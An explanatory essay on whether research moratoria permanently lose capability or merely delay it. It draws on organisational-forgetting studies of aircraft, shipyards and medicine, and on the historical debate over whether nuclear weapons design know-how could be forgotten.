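# Do research moratoria permanently lose capability or merely delay it?

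## What a research halt stops and how its effect can be measured

A research moratorium is a halt, announced as temporary, to a defined kind of research. Scientists have adopted moratoria among themselves, funding agencies have imposed them by withholding grants, and legislatures have written them into law. Governments and companies also halt research with no promise to resume it, usually by cancelling the programme that paid for it. After either kind of halt, the practical question is whether the field can resume where it stopped or has lost something that money and permission cannot quickly restore.

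Writers on technology disagree about whether a halt can permanently remove a capability or only delay it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, finds no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay the major past shifts in production technology, though it acknowledges that the historical record is sparse. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi came close to the opposite view about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense".

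Both claims could be true because they address different questions. The economic claim is about whether a technology transforms production in the long run, wherever it comes from. MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether people could still build a particular device without reinventing much of it. People disagree about moratoria partly because they mix up these questions and partly because they use the word "moratorium" loosely.

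### Moratoria, bans and cancellations

The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where it meant a deferment of debt payment that the emperor granted by edict. Robert Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US commission then deliberating on human cloning, distinguishes two modern uses. A true moratorium suspends an activity pending further analysis or some other action. His classic example is from the mid-1970s, when scientists paused recombinant DNA experiments, which splice genes from different organisms, while they worked out safety guidelines. The other use is for "a ban I don't want to call a ban", where it is disingenuous to suggest that the halt will end. He put Congress's restrictions on federal money for embryo and fetal research in this second category, because they were temporary only in the sense that funding laws expire.

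Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, offer a way to check which use applies. Anyone designing a moratorium has to settle its scope, who adopts it, whom it binds, and what conditions end it, which may be a date, an outside event or a decision rule such as a majority vote. If those conditions could never be met, the halt is effectively a ban.

A halt can also occur without officially being called a moratorium. In 1999 twelve member states of the European Union, enough to block approvals, announced that they would suspend new authorisations of genetically modified crops until stricter rules were in place. The first approval under the new rules came in April 2004. Most observers call the interval a moratorium, but the EU's official position is that there never was one. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* describes similar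 reluctance at the World Health Organization, where the codirector of an expert committee dismissed a "vague moratorium" even though the actual proposal was quite specific.

For the fate of a field, the instrument matters as much as the intention.

- **Voluntary moratoria** rest on reputation and shared norms. The recombinant DNA pause was one. So was the 2012 pause in gain-of-function research on bird flu, meaning experiments that make a virus more contagious or more dangerous.
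- **Funding pauses** remove one payer and leave others free to continue. The later US federal pause on gain-of-function work belongs here, as do the American limits on embryonic stem cell research.
- **Legal bans** reach private money as well, but only as far as the border. Several countries have banned some kinds of embryo research outright.
- **Cancelled programmes** forbid nothing. Anyone may carry on, but the budget, the orders and the team have gone. Supersonic airliners and abandoned reactor designs are mostly cases of this kind.

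Nuclear weapons design is a hybrid, in which governments stopped test explosions while their laboratories stayed open.

The legal form of a halt also determines who can lift it. In 1997 the US committee overseeing gene therapy said it would "not at present entertain proposals" for heritable changes to human DNA, and it could have dropped that policy after announcing the change. Germany had made such changes a crime, so only its parliament could lift the ban. Cook-Deegan thought the German approach was risky because legislators cannot foresee the uses of a young technology. His example was a proposed technique to prevent mothers from passing mitochondrial disease to their children, which the German law very probably banned even though its drafters had other dangers in mind.

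### The parts of a capability

Capability here means the ability to do something in practice. It requires knowledge, which comes in two forms that survive a halt very differently. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definitions. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store it, copy it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". It consists of skill and judgement, which people acquire largely by working alongside those who already have them.

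Experts tend to underrate the role of tacit knowledge. According to an article by MacKenzie and Spinardi in The Independent, Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised him not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the design work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, and a large share of them worked on engineering problems whose difficulty the physicists had underestimated.

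Equipment, suppliers and demand make up the rest. Demand means customers and funders who are willing to pay, and it is partly cultural. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and argues that disarmament becomes hard to reverse when the whole network unravels. On that view, a country could keep its blueprints and machine tools and still lose the capability because nobody who could fund it still sees a reason to.

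For *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (1993), Birkler, Large and colleagues at the RAND research institute studied American aircraft and missile production lines that had closed and reopened, and asked manufacturers what a restart required. The manufacturers largely agreed on which physical assets, data and know-how were needed. The RAND team recommended filming the assembly work and interviewing key shop-floor staff before a line closed, so that an entirely new workforce could take over years later. This would cost little, in some cases less than disposing of the tools under government rules. But contractors had little incentive to store bulky equipment for a restart that might never come.

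A halt usually affects demand first, because permission or money ends on a known day. People and suppliers leave gradually as they find other work. Equipment lasts until somebody scraps it or needs the space, and documents tend to last longest. A short voluntary moratorium may reduce only demand, because laboratories keep paying salaries and their staff use much the same skills on permitted experiments. Cancelling a programme can set off the whole sequence of losses within months.

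Some research inputs continue during a halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), for example, models a pause on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) in which computing power keeps growing throughout.

### Four outcomes and two measures

A research halt can have four outcomes, and more than one often occurs at once. The field may return to its former level after the restart. It may lose skills as experienced people leave. The work may move to a country or a funder outside the restriction. Or researchers may switch to a permitted method that reaches the same goal, as some did when they developed sources of stem cells other than embryos.

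The measured effect of a moratorium depends on whether capability is counted in one country or worldwide. When a research group emigrates, its old country loses an ability, but the world loses perhaps a few months. Anyone who claims that a moratorium "destroyed" or "barely affected" a field therefore needs to specify where the effect occurred.

Two measures of a halt's effect are in common use, often without a clear distinction between them. Restoration time is how long a field takes after restarting to regain the level it had when it stopped. Lag is how far the field is behind where it would have been without the halt.

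A hypothetical field is at level 10 and gains one level a year. Research stops for two years and the field loses one level, so it restarts at level 9. The table shows its progress after the restart at the old rate and at double that rate.

| Years since the halt began | Level with no halt | Restart at old speed | Restart at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 (restart) | 12 | 9 | 9 |
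| 2.5 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | 15 |

If the field resumes at its old speed, it returns to level 10 after one year and has recovered by the first measure. But it stays permanently three steps behind where it would have been without the halt, because it missed two steps during the halt and lost one to forgetting. If it resumes at double speed, it returns to level 10 in six months and closes the three-step gap in three years.

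In general, suppose a field would have gained *g* steps a year, but it stops for *T* years, loses *f* steps and restarts at *s* steps a year. Its restoration time is *f*/*s*. Its lag at the restart is *gT* + *f*, and closing that lag takes (*gT* + *f*)/(*s* − *g*) years, provided that *s* is greater than *g*. If the field loses nothing, *f* and the restoration time are both zero, but it still trails by *gT* steps and can catch up only by advancing faster than *g*.

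Civil nuclear power may be a real example. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes how each doubling of nuclear capacity at first cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders learned more slowly how to make them cheaper and safer. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and says the United States "essentially destroyed its own nuclear power industry". That seems too strong for a country that went on running dozens of reactors. Much of the damage was practice that builders never got, which belongs in *gT* rather than *f*.

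Restoration time is the easier of the two to observe because it appears in a field's own records. Birkler and colleagues had data on seven actual restarts and several planned ones. For major aircraft, the first delivery came about three years after the restart contract. That matches the normal lead time for the slowest components, so the delay may be due more to suppliers than to forgetting. The first restarted aircraft took roughly half the production labour and about a fifth of the engineering labour of the original first aircraft.

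These figures are encouraging, but they compare a restart with a new design, which is the choice a defence buyer faces. Measuring restoration time requires a comparison with the last aircraft built before the shutdown, which would normally have taken far less labour than the first. The sample is also biased towards recovery, because every system in it was still in service, with maintenance crews and manuals in place. The RAND team had no information on restarts after the original manufacturer had gone.

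Lag is harder to measure because nobody can observe how the field would have progressed without the halt. Researchers have to estimate that progress from the trend before the halt or from a comparable field or country that carried on. If the field was about to slow down anyway, extrapolating the old trend exaggerates the lag.

### Which halts get remembered

That last problem is worst for cancelled projects, because many of them were already in trouble. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were abandoned because of cost as well as worries about risk. If a project was making almost no progress, *g* was close to zero and halting it lost very little, even if the cancellation looked like a serious loss.

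In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas warns that later observers too readily assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He found that some sponsors did think their technology unviable, too expensive or redundant, but others were stopped by political instability or infighting, and a few stopped because they were concerned about the risks. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from the time of the halt, such as test results, order books, or a rival who kept going and succeeded.

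The historical record is also skewed, because historians study halts that end in a dramatic comeback or a scrapped prototype but mostly overlook pauses followed by ordinary work. When bird flu researchers paused their work in January 2012, Grady (2012) wrote in the New York Times article *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* that the only other suspension of biomedical research in the United States had been the recombinant DNA moratorium. But fifteen years earlier, Cook-Deegan had described two decades of federal halts to fetal research.

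Systematic surveys might correct for this, but few exist. Herzog and Parson found the literature on moratoria "strikingly thin", with no earlier study drawing on more than two cases. They assembled twelve cases, seven from diplomacy (including commercial whaling and nuclear testing) and five from science and technology. To qualify, a moratorium had to suspend a well-defined activity and had to have taken effect, and at least some of its proponents had to have intended it as temporary or conditional. They also required significant public debate and an adequate secondary literature, both of which again favor famous cases.

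Herzog and Parson then sorted the cases by purpose. Some moratoria allow time to assess a poorly understood risk, some mark a partial victory in a moral conflict, and some keep negotiators from making tempting moves while they bargain. They rate the recombinant DNA moratorium highly effective because risk assessment and rule-making advanced quickly under it. This rating concerns governance, so a moratorium could be rated highly effective and still leave a field years behind.

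Other collections select cases differently. *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2018) covers a single field and starts from the judgement that policymakers have frequently overreacted to new science. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, many of which still need analysis. They include mechanised sawmills, which English investors neglected for centuries in the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them, and most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. The list is good evidence that people can forgo tempting technologies, but weaker evidence on whether restraint makes them lose skills, because people cannot lose skills they never acquired.

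AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for a narrower set of cases, in which an actor could have expected to gain from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains three investigated cases (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and eleven that are only plausible, including airships and fracking. AI Impacts questions how strong the temptation was even in the three investigated cases, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to whoever built the technology.

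None of these collections is a random sample, and each counts something different, so combining their outcomes would not show how likely a halt is to destroy a capability. Well-documented single cases are more useful because they can show how long a restart took and which missing part delayed it.

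## How fast people and organisations lose unused skill

The skill a field loses during a halt is hard to measure in a laboratory because no two experiments are quite alike. Economists have mostly studied such losses in factories, where a firm that makes the same product hundreds of times knows how much labour each unit took. If labour per unit rises after a halt or slowdown in production, the firm may have lost some of what it had learned. Economists call this loss organisational forgetting.

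### The forgetting equation

The standard model builds on the learning curve. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft took less labour to build as the manufacturer's total output grew. His estimates led engineers to adopt the "20 percent learning curve", on which each doubling of experience cuts the labour per aircraft by 20%. As a formula,

*L* = *A* × *E*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the labour for one unit, *E* is experience, *A* is the labour for the first unit (when *E* is 1) and *b* sets how steeply labour falls. A 20% learning rate corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32.

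In Wright's version, experience is simply the number of units built so far. It can never fall, and an aircraft from twenty years ago counts as much as one from last month. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed this in a 1990 study by letting experience wear away:

*E*(*t*) = *δE*(*t*−1) + *q*(*t*−1)

Here *t* is the month, *q* is that month's output, and *δ* is the share of experience the firm keeps from one month to the next. If *δ* is 1, the firm loses no experience and the equation reduces to Wright's. If *δ* is below 1, the firm has to keep producing just to stay as good as it is.

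When production stops, *q* is zero and experience shrinks to *δ* times its previous level each month. A firm that retains 96% a month and stops for two years has 0.96^24, or about 38%, of its experience left. On a 20% learning curve, the first unit after the restart costs 0.375^(−0.32) times as much as the last unit before the stop, which is about 37% more. Losing more than 60% of its experience raises the firm's costs by a much smaller percentage because the learning curve is flat for an experienced firm.

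The same equation gives the recovery time. Suppose that before the stop the firm had been producing steadily for so long that each month's new experience just replaced what faded. If it restarts at its old rate, then after a year it has about 62% of its old experience, and its costs are still 17% higher than before the stop. It takes nearly four years to regain 90% of its old experience. If it restarts at twice the old rate, it regains all of it in about twelve months.

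### The L-1011 airliner

The 96% figure comes from Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), a study of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar. Lockheed built 250 of these wide-body airliners between 1970 and 1984 and gave Benkard the direct labour hours for each one. The records for the last twelve were incomplete, so the estimates cover the first 238.

The L-1011 is useful for detecting forgetting because Lockheed's output varied widely, from 4 to 42 aircraft a year, as airline demand rose and fell. Earlier researchers had mostly studied military aircraft, which manufacturers tend to build at a steady pace. Under steady production, a firm that learns at 20% and forgets nothing can produce the same record as one that learns at 25% and forgets 5%, so researchers need an uneven schedule to distinguish the two.

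At first, the hours Lockheed needed to build each aircraft fell as an ordinary learning curve predicts. The 112th aircraft, in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had needed. The hours then rose to a peak around the 181st aircraft, which Lockheed completed in March 1980, while output was recovering from a slump. Because of this rise, an ordinary learning curve fits the full series badly, although it fits the first 112 aircraft well.

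Benkard estimated *δ* and the learning rate together. Because productivity also affects output (a firm that builds cheaply can lower its prices and win more orders), Benkard relied on changes in output and experience that could be predicted from outside conditions such as world GDP and the price of oil. Allowing for forgetting explained roughly four-fifths of the variation that the ordinary learning curve did not. The preferred estimate of *δ* was 0.96 a month, so about 61% of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year remained at the end.

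The estimated learning rate was also higher than Wright's, at 35–40% for each doubling of experience, so forgetting adds more labour. With Benkard's own estimate of *b*, 0.63, the two-year stop in the example above would raise the labour needed by about 85%.

Benkard also found that skill was quite specific even within one aircraft programme. In 1978 Lockheed began building a shorter version of the aircraft, the L-1011-500, in the same plants. Experience with the older versions was only about 70% as useful for building the -500 as experience with the -500 itself, and the first -500 took about 25% more labour than an older model would have.

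Much of the forgetting probably came from layoffs and reassignments. When Lockheed cut production it laid off workers, and it often could not rehire the same ones. Its union contract added to the problem by letting senior staff claim vacancies and displace junior colleagues during layoffs, so filling a single job could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Laboratories rarely have such a rule, which is one reason not to apply Lockheed's rate to them directly. Another is that Benkard estimated *δ* from slowdowns at Lockheed, which never stopped production, while the worked example extends it to a complete halt.

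Some economists doubt that Lockheed forgot so much. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a reanalysis by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked on production costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. They looked at strikes, when assembly workers are away but managers stay on. Costs on the L-1011 and on McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. They then built a model of production that included strikes, parts shortages and demands from airlines to strip parts from unfinished aircraft. The model closely matched the MD-80's costs, including a rise during a production build-up that might otherwise have looked like forgetting. When they applied it to the L-1011, they found that forgetting played a much smaller role than Benkard had found.

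The point about parts is sound, because a firm that raises output quickly may run short of components and hire novices at the same time, and both push up its hours. But Kleiner and his colleagues had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a proxy. The strikes are also a weak test of a long halt, because strikers usually return to the same jobs after weeks or months, whereas Lockheed's laid-off workers often did not return. The reanalysis suggests that 39% a year is more an upper estimate for Lockheed than a typical one.

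### The Liberty ships

Argote, Beckman and Epple had developed their equation to study the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. They estimated far faster forgetting than Benkard did. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay by kingcnut that draws on the physicist César Hidalgo's book *The Infinite Alphabet*, reports that they concluded the yards lost 15–25% of their knowledge every month. At that rate, a yard would keep at most about 14% of its knowledge after a year.

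Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the yards' original records in the US National Archives. His estimates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's rate as 3–6% a month and infers that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right only at the top of the range, since at 3% a month the yard would still have 69% of its knowledge after a year.

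The richer records let Thompson account for what each yard was building, which probably explains much of the difference. When a yard switches to a more complicated ship, its hours per ship go up. In a model that treats all ships as alike, that increase can look like forgetting. Thompson also tried other forms of the learning curve and examined the effect of staff turnover.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) found that the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, was strongly associated with investment in equipment and with a fall in quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop dangerous fractures. So some of the gain that earlier researchers had attributed to learning came from better machinery or from building lower-quality ships. The model estimates learning and forgetting from the same figures, so an error in one estimate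 can distort the other.

The table applies each estimate to a two-year stop. It uses the 20% learning curve throughout, so that the differences in cost come only from *δ*.

| Estimate | Experience kept each month | Kept after two years | Cost at restart, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 75–85% | 0.1–2% | 3.5 to 9 times |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 96% | 37.5% | 1.37 times |
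| Thompson, Liberty ships, in Hidalgo's account | 94–97% | 23–48% | 1.27 to 1.6 times |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, if forgetting is zero | 100% | 100% | no change |

The highest figure is hard to believe. The time the yards took to build a ship fell about eightfold during the war, so a ninefold increase would leave an experienced yard worse off than when it opened. Either the rate is too high or forgetting slows over time, in which case a constant *δ* overstates the damage from long stops. Thompson's and Benkard's estimates are compatible, and together they suggest that a two-year stop in heavy manufacturing raises costs by between zero and about 60%, or more where the learning curve is steep. After such a stop, a firm is less efficient but can still build the product.

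### Forgetting by people and loss of people

Neither the aircraft nor the ship records show whether workers forgot their skills or took them elsewhere. The difference matters for a moratorium because a funder can keep people employed while forbidding their experiments.

David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated skill lost by people who stay from skill lost when people leave, using data on ambulance companies in Mississippi. State records identified the paramedic on every call-out, so they could track both individuals and companies. They measured performance by how long an injured patient spent outside hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. For each quarter of a year, they estimated how much earlier experience still helped the company. The company retained about 77% of a paramedic's experience if that person had stayed, and about 37% if they had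 left.

The loss from turnover was therefore nearly twice the loss from fading skill. These losses compound, so after a year a company keeps about 35% of the value of a remaining employee's old experience and about 2% of a former employee's. Companies keep some of the value of a former employee's experience for a while, perhaps because colleagues have picked up their methods.

These rates of decay are much higher than Lockheed's, yet they did little harm. A paramedic with 50% more experience was only about 40 seconds faster per patient, or 2% of the average time. Fast forgetting matters only if experience made a large difference, which press reports of "lost expertise" after a closure seldom address.

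People forget some skills faster than others. Charles Bailey's *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (1989) distinguishes procedural tasks, such as operating a computer, from continuous-control tasks, such as riding a bicycle, which people may hardly forget. Bailey paid volunteers to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and dismantle a mechanical device, then had them repeat the task up to 114 days later. According to David and Brachet, who cite the experiment, skill decay depends mainly on how much a person had learned and how much time has passed. Much laboratory work consists of long procedures, so it is probably among the skills people forget more easily.

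Medicine offers better evidence about highly trained people. Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab (2026), in *Physician Learning and Forgetting*, studied US military doctors whose normal practice was interrupted by combat deployments. The choice of who deploys, and for how long, is nearly random, so the doctors who leave should not differ much from those who stay. In the first two months after surgeons returned, their patients were readmitted to hospital 48% more often, but the surgeons were back to normal within six months. Obstetricians took longer to recover and performed more caesarean sections for up to nine months, which the paper interprets as a deeper change in clinical judgement.

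Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014), in *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, found that after a break, heart surgeons used fewer resources on their patients and had worse results. This is consistent with surgeons becoming less alert to life-threatening complications, which then go untreated. If their hands had merely slowed down, they would be expected to use more resources.

These effects are serious for patients, but an interrupted specialist recovers in months, whereas the factory in the worked example takes years to rebuild its experience at the old rate of output. The surgeons may have recovered faster partly because they returned to hospitals where everyone else had kept operating. A moratorium interrupts a whole field at once, so researchers who return to the forbidden technique may find no colleague who is still in practice.

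### From production to research

Lockheed wanted its two-hundredth aircraft to be much like its hundredth, but a laboratory gains little by repeating an experiment that has already worked. Research therefore has no cost per discovery that falls smoothly with experience, so economists cannot estimate *δ* directly for a research field. They have instead looked at what happened to scientists' publications after a sudden shock.

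Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares how losing scientists and losing buildings affected research at German and Austrian universities. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and during the war Allied bombing destroyed university buildings. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, and bomb damage also varied widely, so Waldinger could compare the departments' later publications. Losing a tenth of the scientists reduced a department's output several times as much as losing a tenth of the buildings. The bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind around 1980. Losing eminent scientists did the most damage, partly because departments then found it harder to recruit good successors.

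This is strong evidence that people matter more than buildings, but a moratorium would do less damage. The Nazi government expelled these scientists, and few ever returned. Their departments were more like cancelled programmes than paused ones, especially those that lost their leading scientists.

A field can also lose contact with new ideas while keeping its staff and buildings. The First World War cut scientists on each side off from the other's journals and meetings, and afterwards Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues for several years. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on work from their own side. After 1914, the first group published less in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. The new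 terms they introduced also appeared less often in later patents.

Everyone in that study was allowed to keep working, so the damage came from isolation alone. A moratorium need not isolate scientists, because those who pause an experiment can still read, meet and argue about it, and during a worldwide pause no other country moves ahead. A national ban carries more risk of isolation if it discourages researchers from following work that they may not do themselves.

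Interrupted grants are the closest parallel to a funding pause. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Wei Yang Tham and three colleagues followed the staff of American laboratories whose federal health grants were renewed late. In laboratories that depended on a single large grant, a gap of more than 30 days made staff markedly more likely to stop working in the United States. Some appear to have left the country for good, and trainees were affected most. These laboratories had good reason to expect their funding to return. Staff have less reason to wait when grants end outright, as many did when the US government terminated research grants in 2025.

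The length of a halt is therefore a poor predictor of how much skill is lost. If staff go unpaid, some can leave within a few weeks, and the ambulance companies kept little of the experience of workers who left. If the staff stay, related work preserves part of their skill, as Benkard found with similar aircraft. Suppose that researchers spend a two-year moratorium on permitted experiments, and that each month of this work counts for 70% of a month on the forbidden technique, the same proportion as for work on the older L-1011s when building the -500. With *δ* at 0.96 and a steady pace of work before the halt, they would retain about 81% of their experience, compared with 37.5% with no related work. On a 20% learning curve, their costs at the restart would be 7% higher than before the halt instead of 37% higher.

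The 70% figure comes from an aircraft factory, and the true figure would vary widely between fields. A virologist barred from making a virus more contagious can still grow and sequence other viruses. A team that designs one unusual kind of machine may have nothing similar to work on.

How fast a field loses skill also depends on where that skill is kept. Benkard noted that economists had documented forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, all of which are labour-intensive, rely on the skill of individual workers and have high turnover. Many university laboratories fit that description, since students and junior researchers do much of the bench work and leave after a few years. In industries such as chemicals and semiconductors, learning mostly consists of engineers' adjustments to the process, which stay in the plant. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality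 Performance?* (2015), which covers 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer, found that improvements built into technology faded less than those that depended on workers or routines.

Finally, some experience loses its value whether or not research stops. David and Brachet point out that when technology changes, a firm loses less by replacing experienced workers, because much of what they know is already obsolete. In a fast-moving field, researchers would have had to abandon old techniques and learn new ones even without a pause. Counting every skill they forget during a halt therefore overstates the harm, except where the field still depends on an old technique.

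## Whether nuclear weapons know-how can be forgotten

The strongest argument that a halt can destroy a capability outright concerns nuclear weapons, an old technology that several governments still depend on. When the United States stopped testing them in 1992, it also stopped developing new designs, but it kept its existing warheads and needed people who understood them.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the usual view, that nobody can uninvent the bomb, assumes all the important knowledge is written down (reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996). One group of American defence scholars who held this view compared the bomb's discovery to the discovery of fire. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed that if all the important knowledge were written down, it would be safe from loss, because the relevant physics has been public for decades.

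But designing a nuclear weapon also takes tacit knowledge, chiefly the judgement of experienced designers, which is lost if they all die without training successors. If design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, a later team could not simply copy the old weapons from the surviving drawings and documents. It would have to rediscover much of what the first designers had learned, and this might be no easier the second time.

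MacKenzie and Spinardi compared recovering lost nuclear weapons know-how with relearning flint knapping. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the skills of Stone Age toolmakers, but nobody can be sure that they work the stone in the same way.

Supporters of a test ban had made similar arguments since the early 1950s. MacKenzie and Spinardi added evidence about how designers work and how the bomb spread. They did not discuss whether a two-generation halt was likely or desirable.

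### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the nuclear weapons laboratories on unclassified matters. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs only approximated reality and that it took experience to know when to trust them. One had tried to write this experience down in a classified textbook but found it "too dynamic".

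Even a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Few people got that far. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another estimated about seventy.

Production workers also learned to rely on judgement, because written specifications were never exact enough to guarantee that a new batch would match the old one. When a part had a nick or a scratch, the plant could ask the laboratory whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150–200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

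The designers interviewed had a motive to say that expertise depended on testing, because this was also an argument against a test ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this, but pointed out that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computing specialists, who had reason to promote their programs, did not claim that the programs were enough on their own. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. Simpler designs might need much less judgement.

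### How long later programmes took

The dates MacKenzie and Spinardi collected show that countries that built a bomb after the Americans took longer to do it, although they should have been faster if documents were enough.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years taken | Personal contact with an earlier team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
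| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but its leader, Yuli Khariton, said Soviet scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people to staff the first design centre, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number.

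Britain had people as well as documents, since more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 British planners expected a postwar atomic research establishment to have fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

Livermore is a useful comparison because it could draw on the American supply of nuclear material and, from its founding in 1952, had access to Los Alamos's documents. But the two laboratories were on bad terms, and few of Livermore's first staff had designed a weapon. Its first two tests failed, the third was a disappointment, and it had no success until March 1955. It struggled partly because it had deliberately chosen to try something new rather than copy Los Alamos.

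Iraq later searched the literature thoroughly and bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies, but after some fifteen years of work it still had no weapon when the 1991 Gulf War began. A shortage of skilled people held it back, as did a 1981 Israeli air raid that disabled the reactor it may have been counting on for bomb material.

It is hard to say how much of any programme's time went on recovering judgement, because all these countries had to produce nuclear material as well as design a weapon, and they differed in money, staff and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore declined to estimate how long design takes by itself. They also reported that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which counts against a strong version of their argument. Soviet, French and Chinese teams with little or no personal contact with earlier designers had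 learned to design nuclear weapons in less than a decade.

"Uninvention" therefore means a restoration time about as long as the original development, which took three to nine years in these five countries. That delay would be a severe loss for a government that needed a weapon quickly, but the government could still build one eventually.

### What a later effort would still know

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves gave reasons to expect a faster recovery. A later team would know that a nuclear weapon is possible. During the Second World War, French, German and Soviet physicists were much less sure of this than their British and American colleagues, and the German and Soviet governments would not commit resources on the American scale. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top priority. Britain's 1952 test helped persuade the French that a country did not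 have to be a superpower to build a bomb. Later programmes also knew which broad approaches had worked, so they could avoid pursuing several at once.

Some of the relevant skill would also survive in civilian nuclear power and conventional military engineering. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. A long halt is therefore most likely to remove the ability to make the refined, reliable weapons in modern arsenals.

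They thought that even if no government disarmed, much of the existing skill in designing nuclear weapons could be lost by accident as designers retired and tests stopped.

### Keeping the skill alive without tests

The United States has partly tested that prediction. After underground testing ended in 1992, Congress required the Department of Energy to set up a programme, known as stockpile stewardship, to maintain the weapons without it. The programme combines computer simulation with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, the programme's facilities have helped the laboratories understand the physics better and recruit and train a new generation of staff.

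Designers had proved themselves mainly through tests, so their training had to change when testing stopped in 1992. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and described men in tears over how colleagues had received their ideas. Senior managers at both laboratories say that the weapons' reliability still depends on expert judgement, and that stewardship now builds and checks this judgement as testing once did.

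Meanwhile, the designers with test experience were leaving. Fialka (2000) reported in *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* that John Richter, who retired from Los Alamos in the late 1990s, had designed 42 tested warheads, compared with the 45 China had tested in its entire history.

Los Alamos National Laboratory has also tried to recover old records. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes in a Denver vault, filled with laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and drawings from Rocky Flats. That plant made most of the plutonium cores in the American stockpile until production there ended in 1989. In a 2026 magazine issue about knowledge, Los Alamos described both its research archive and new ways of teaching weapons staff.

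Even if tacit knowledge matters, MacKenzie and Spinardi may have overstated the importance of nuclear testing, which they considered crucial to acquiring it. Their own interviewees also learned from non-nuclear experiments, reviews by senior colleagues and the factories' questions about flawed parts. Designers could learn only so much from tests, which showed the overall result but not every step that led to it. They could keep learning from the other sources after 1992.

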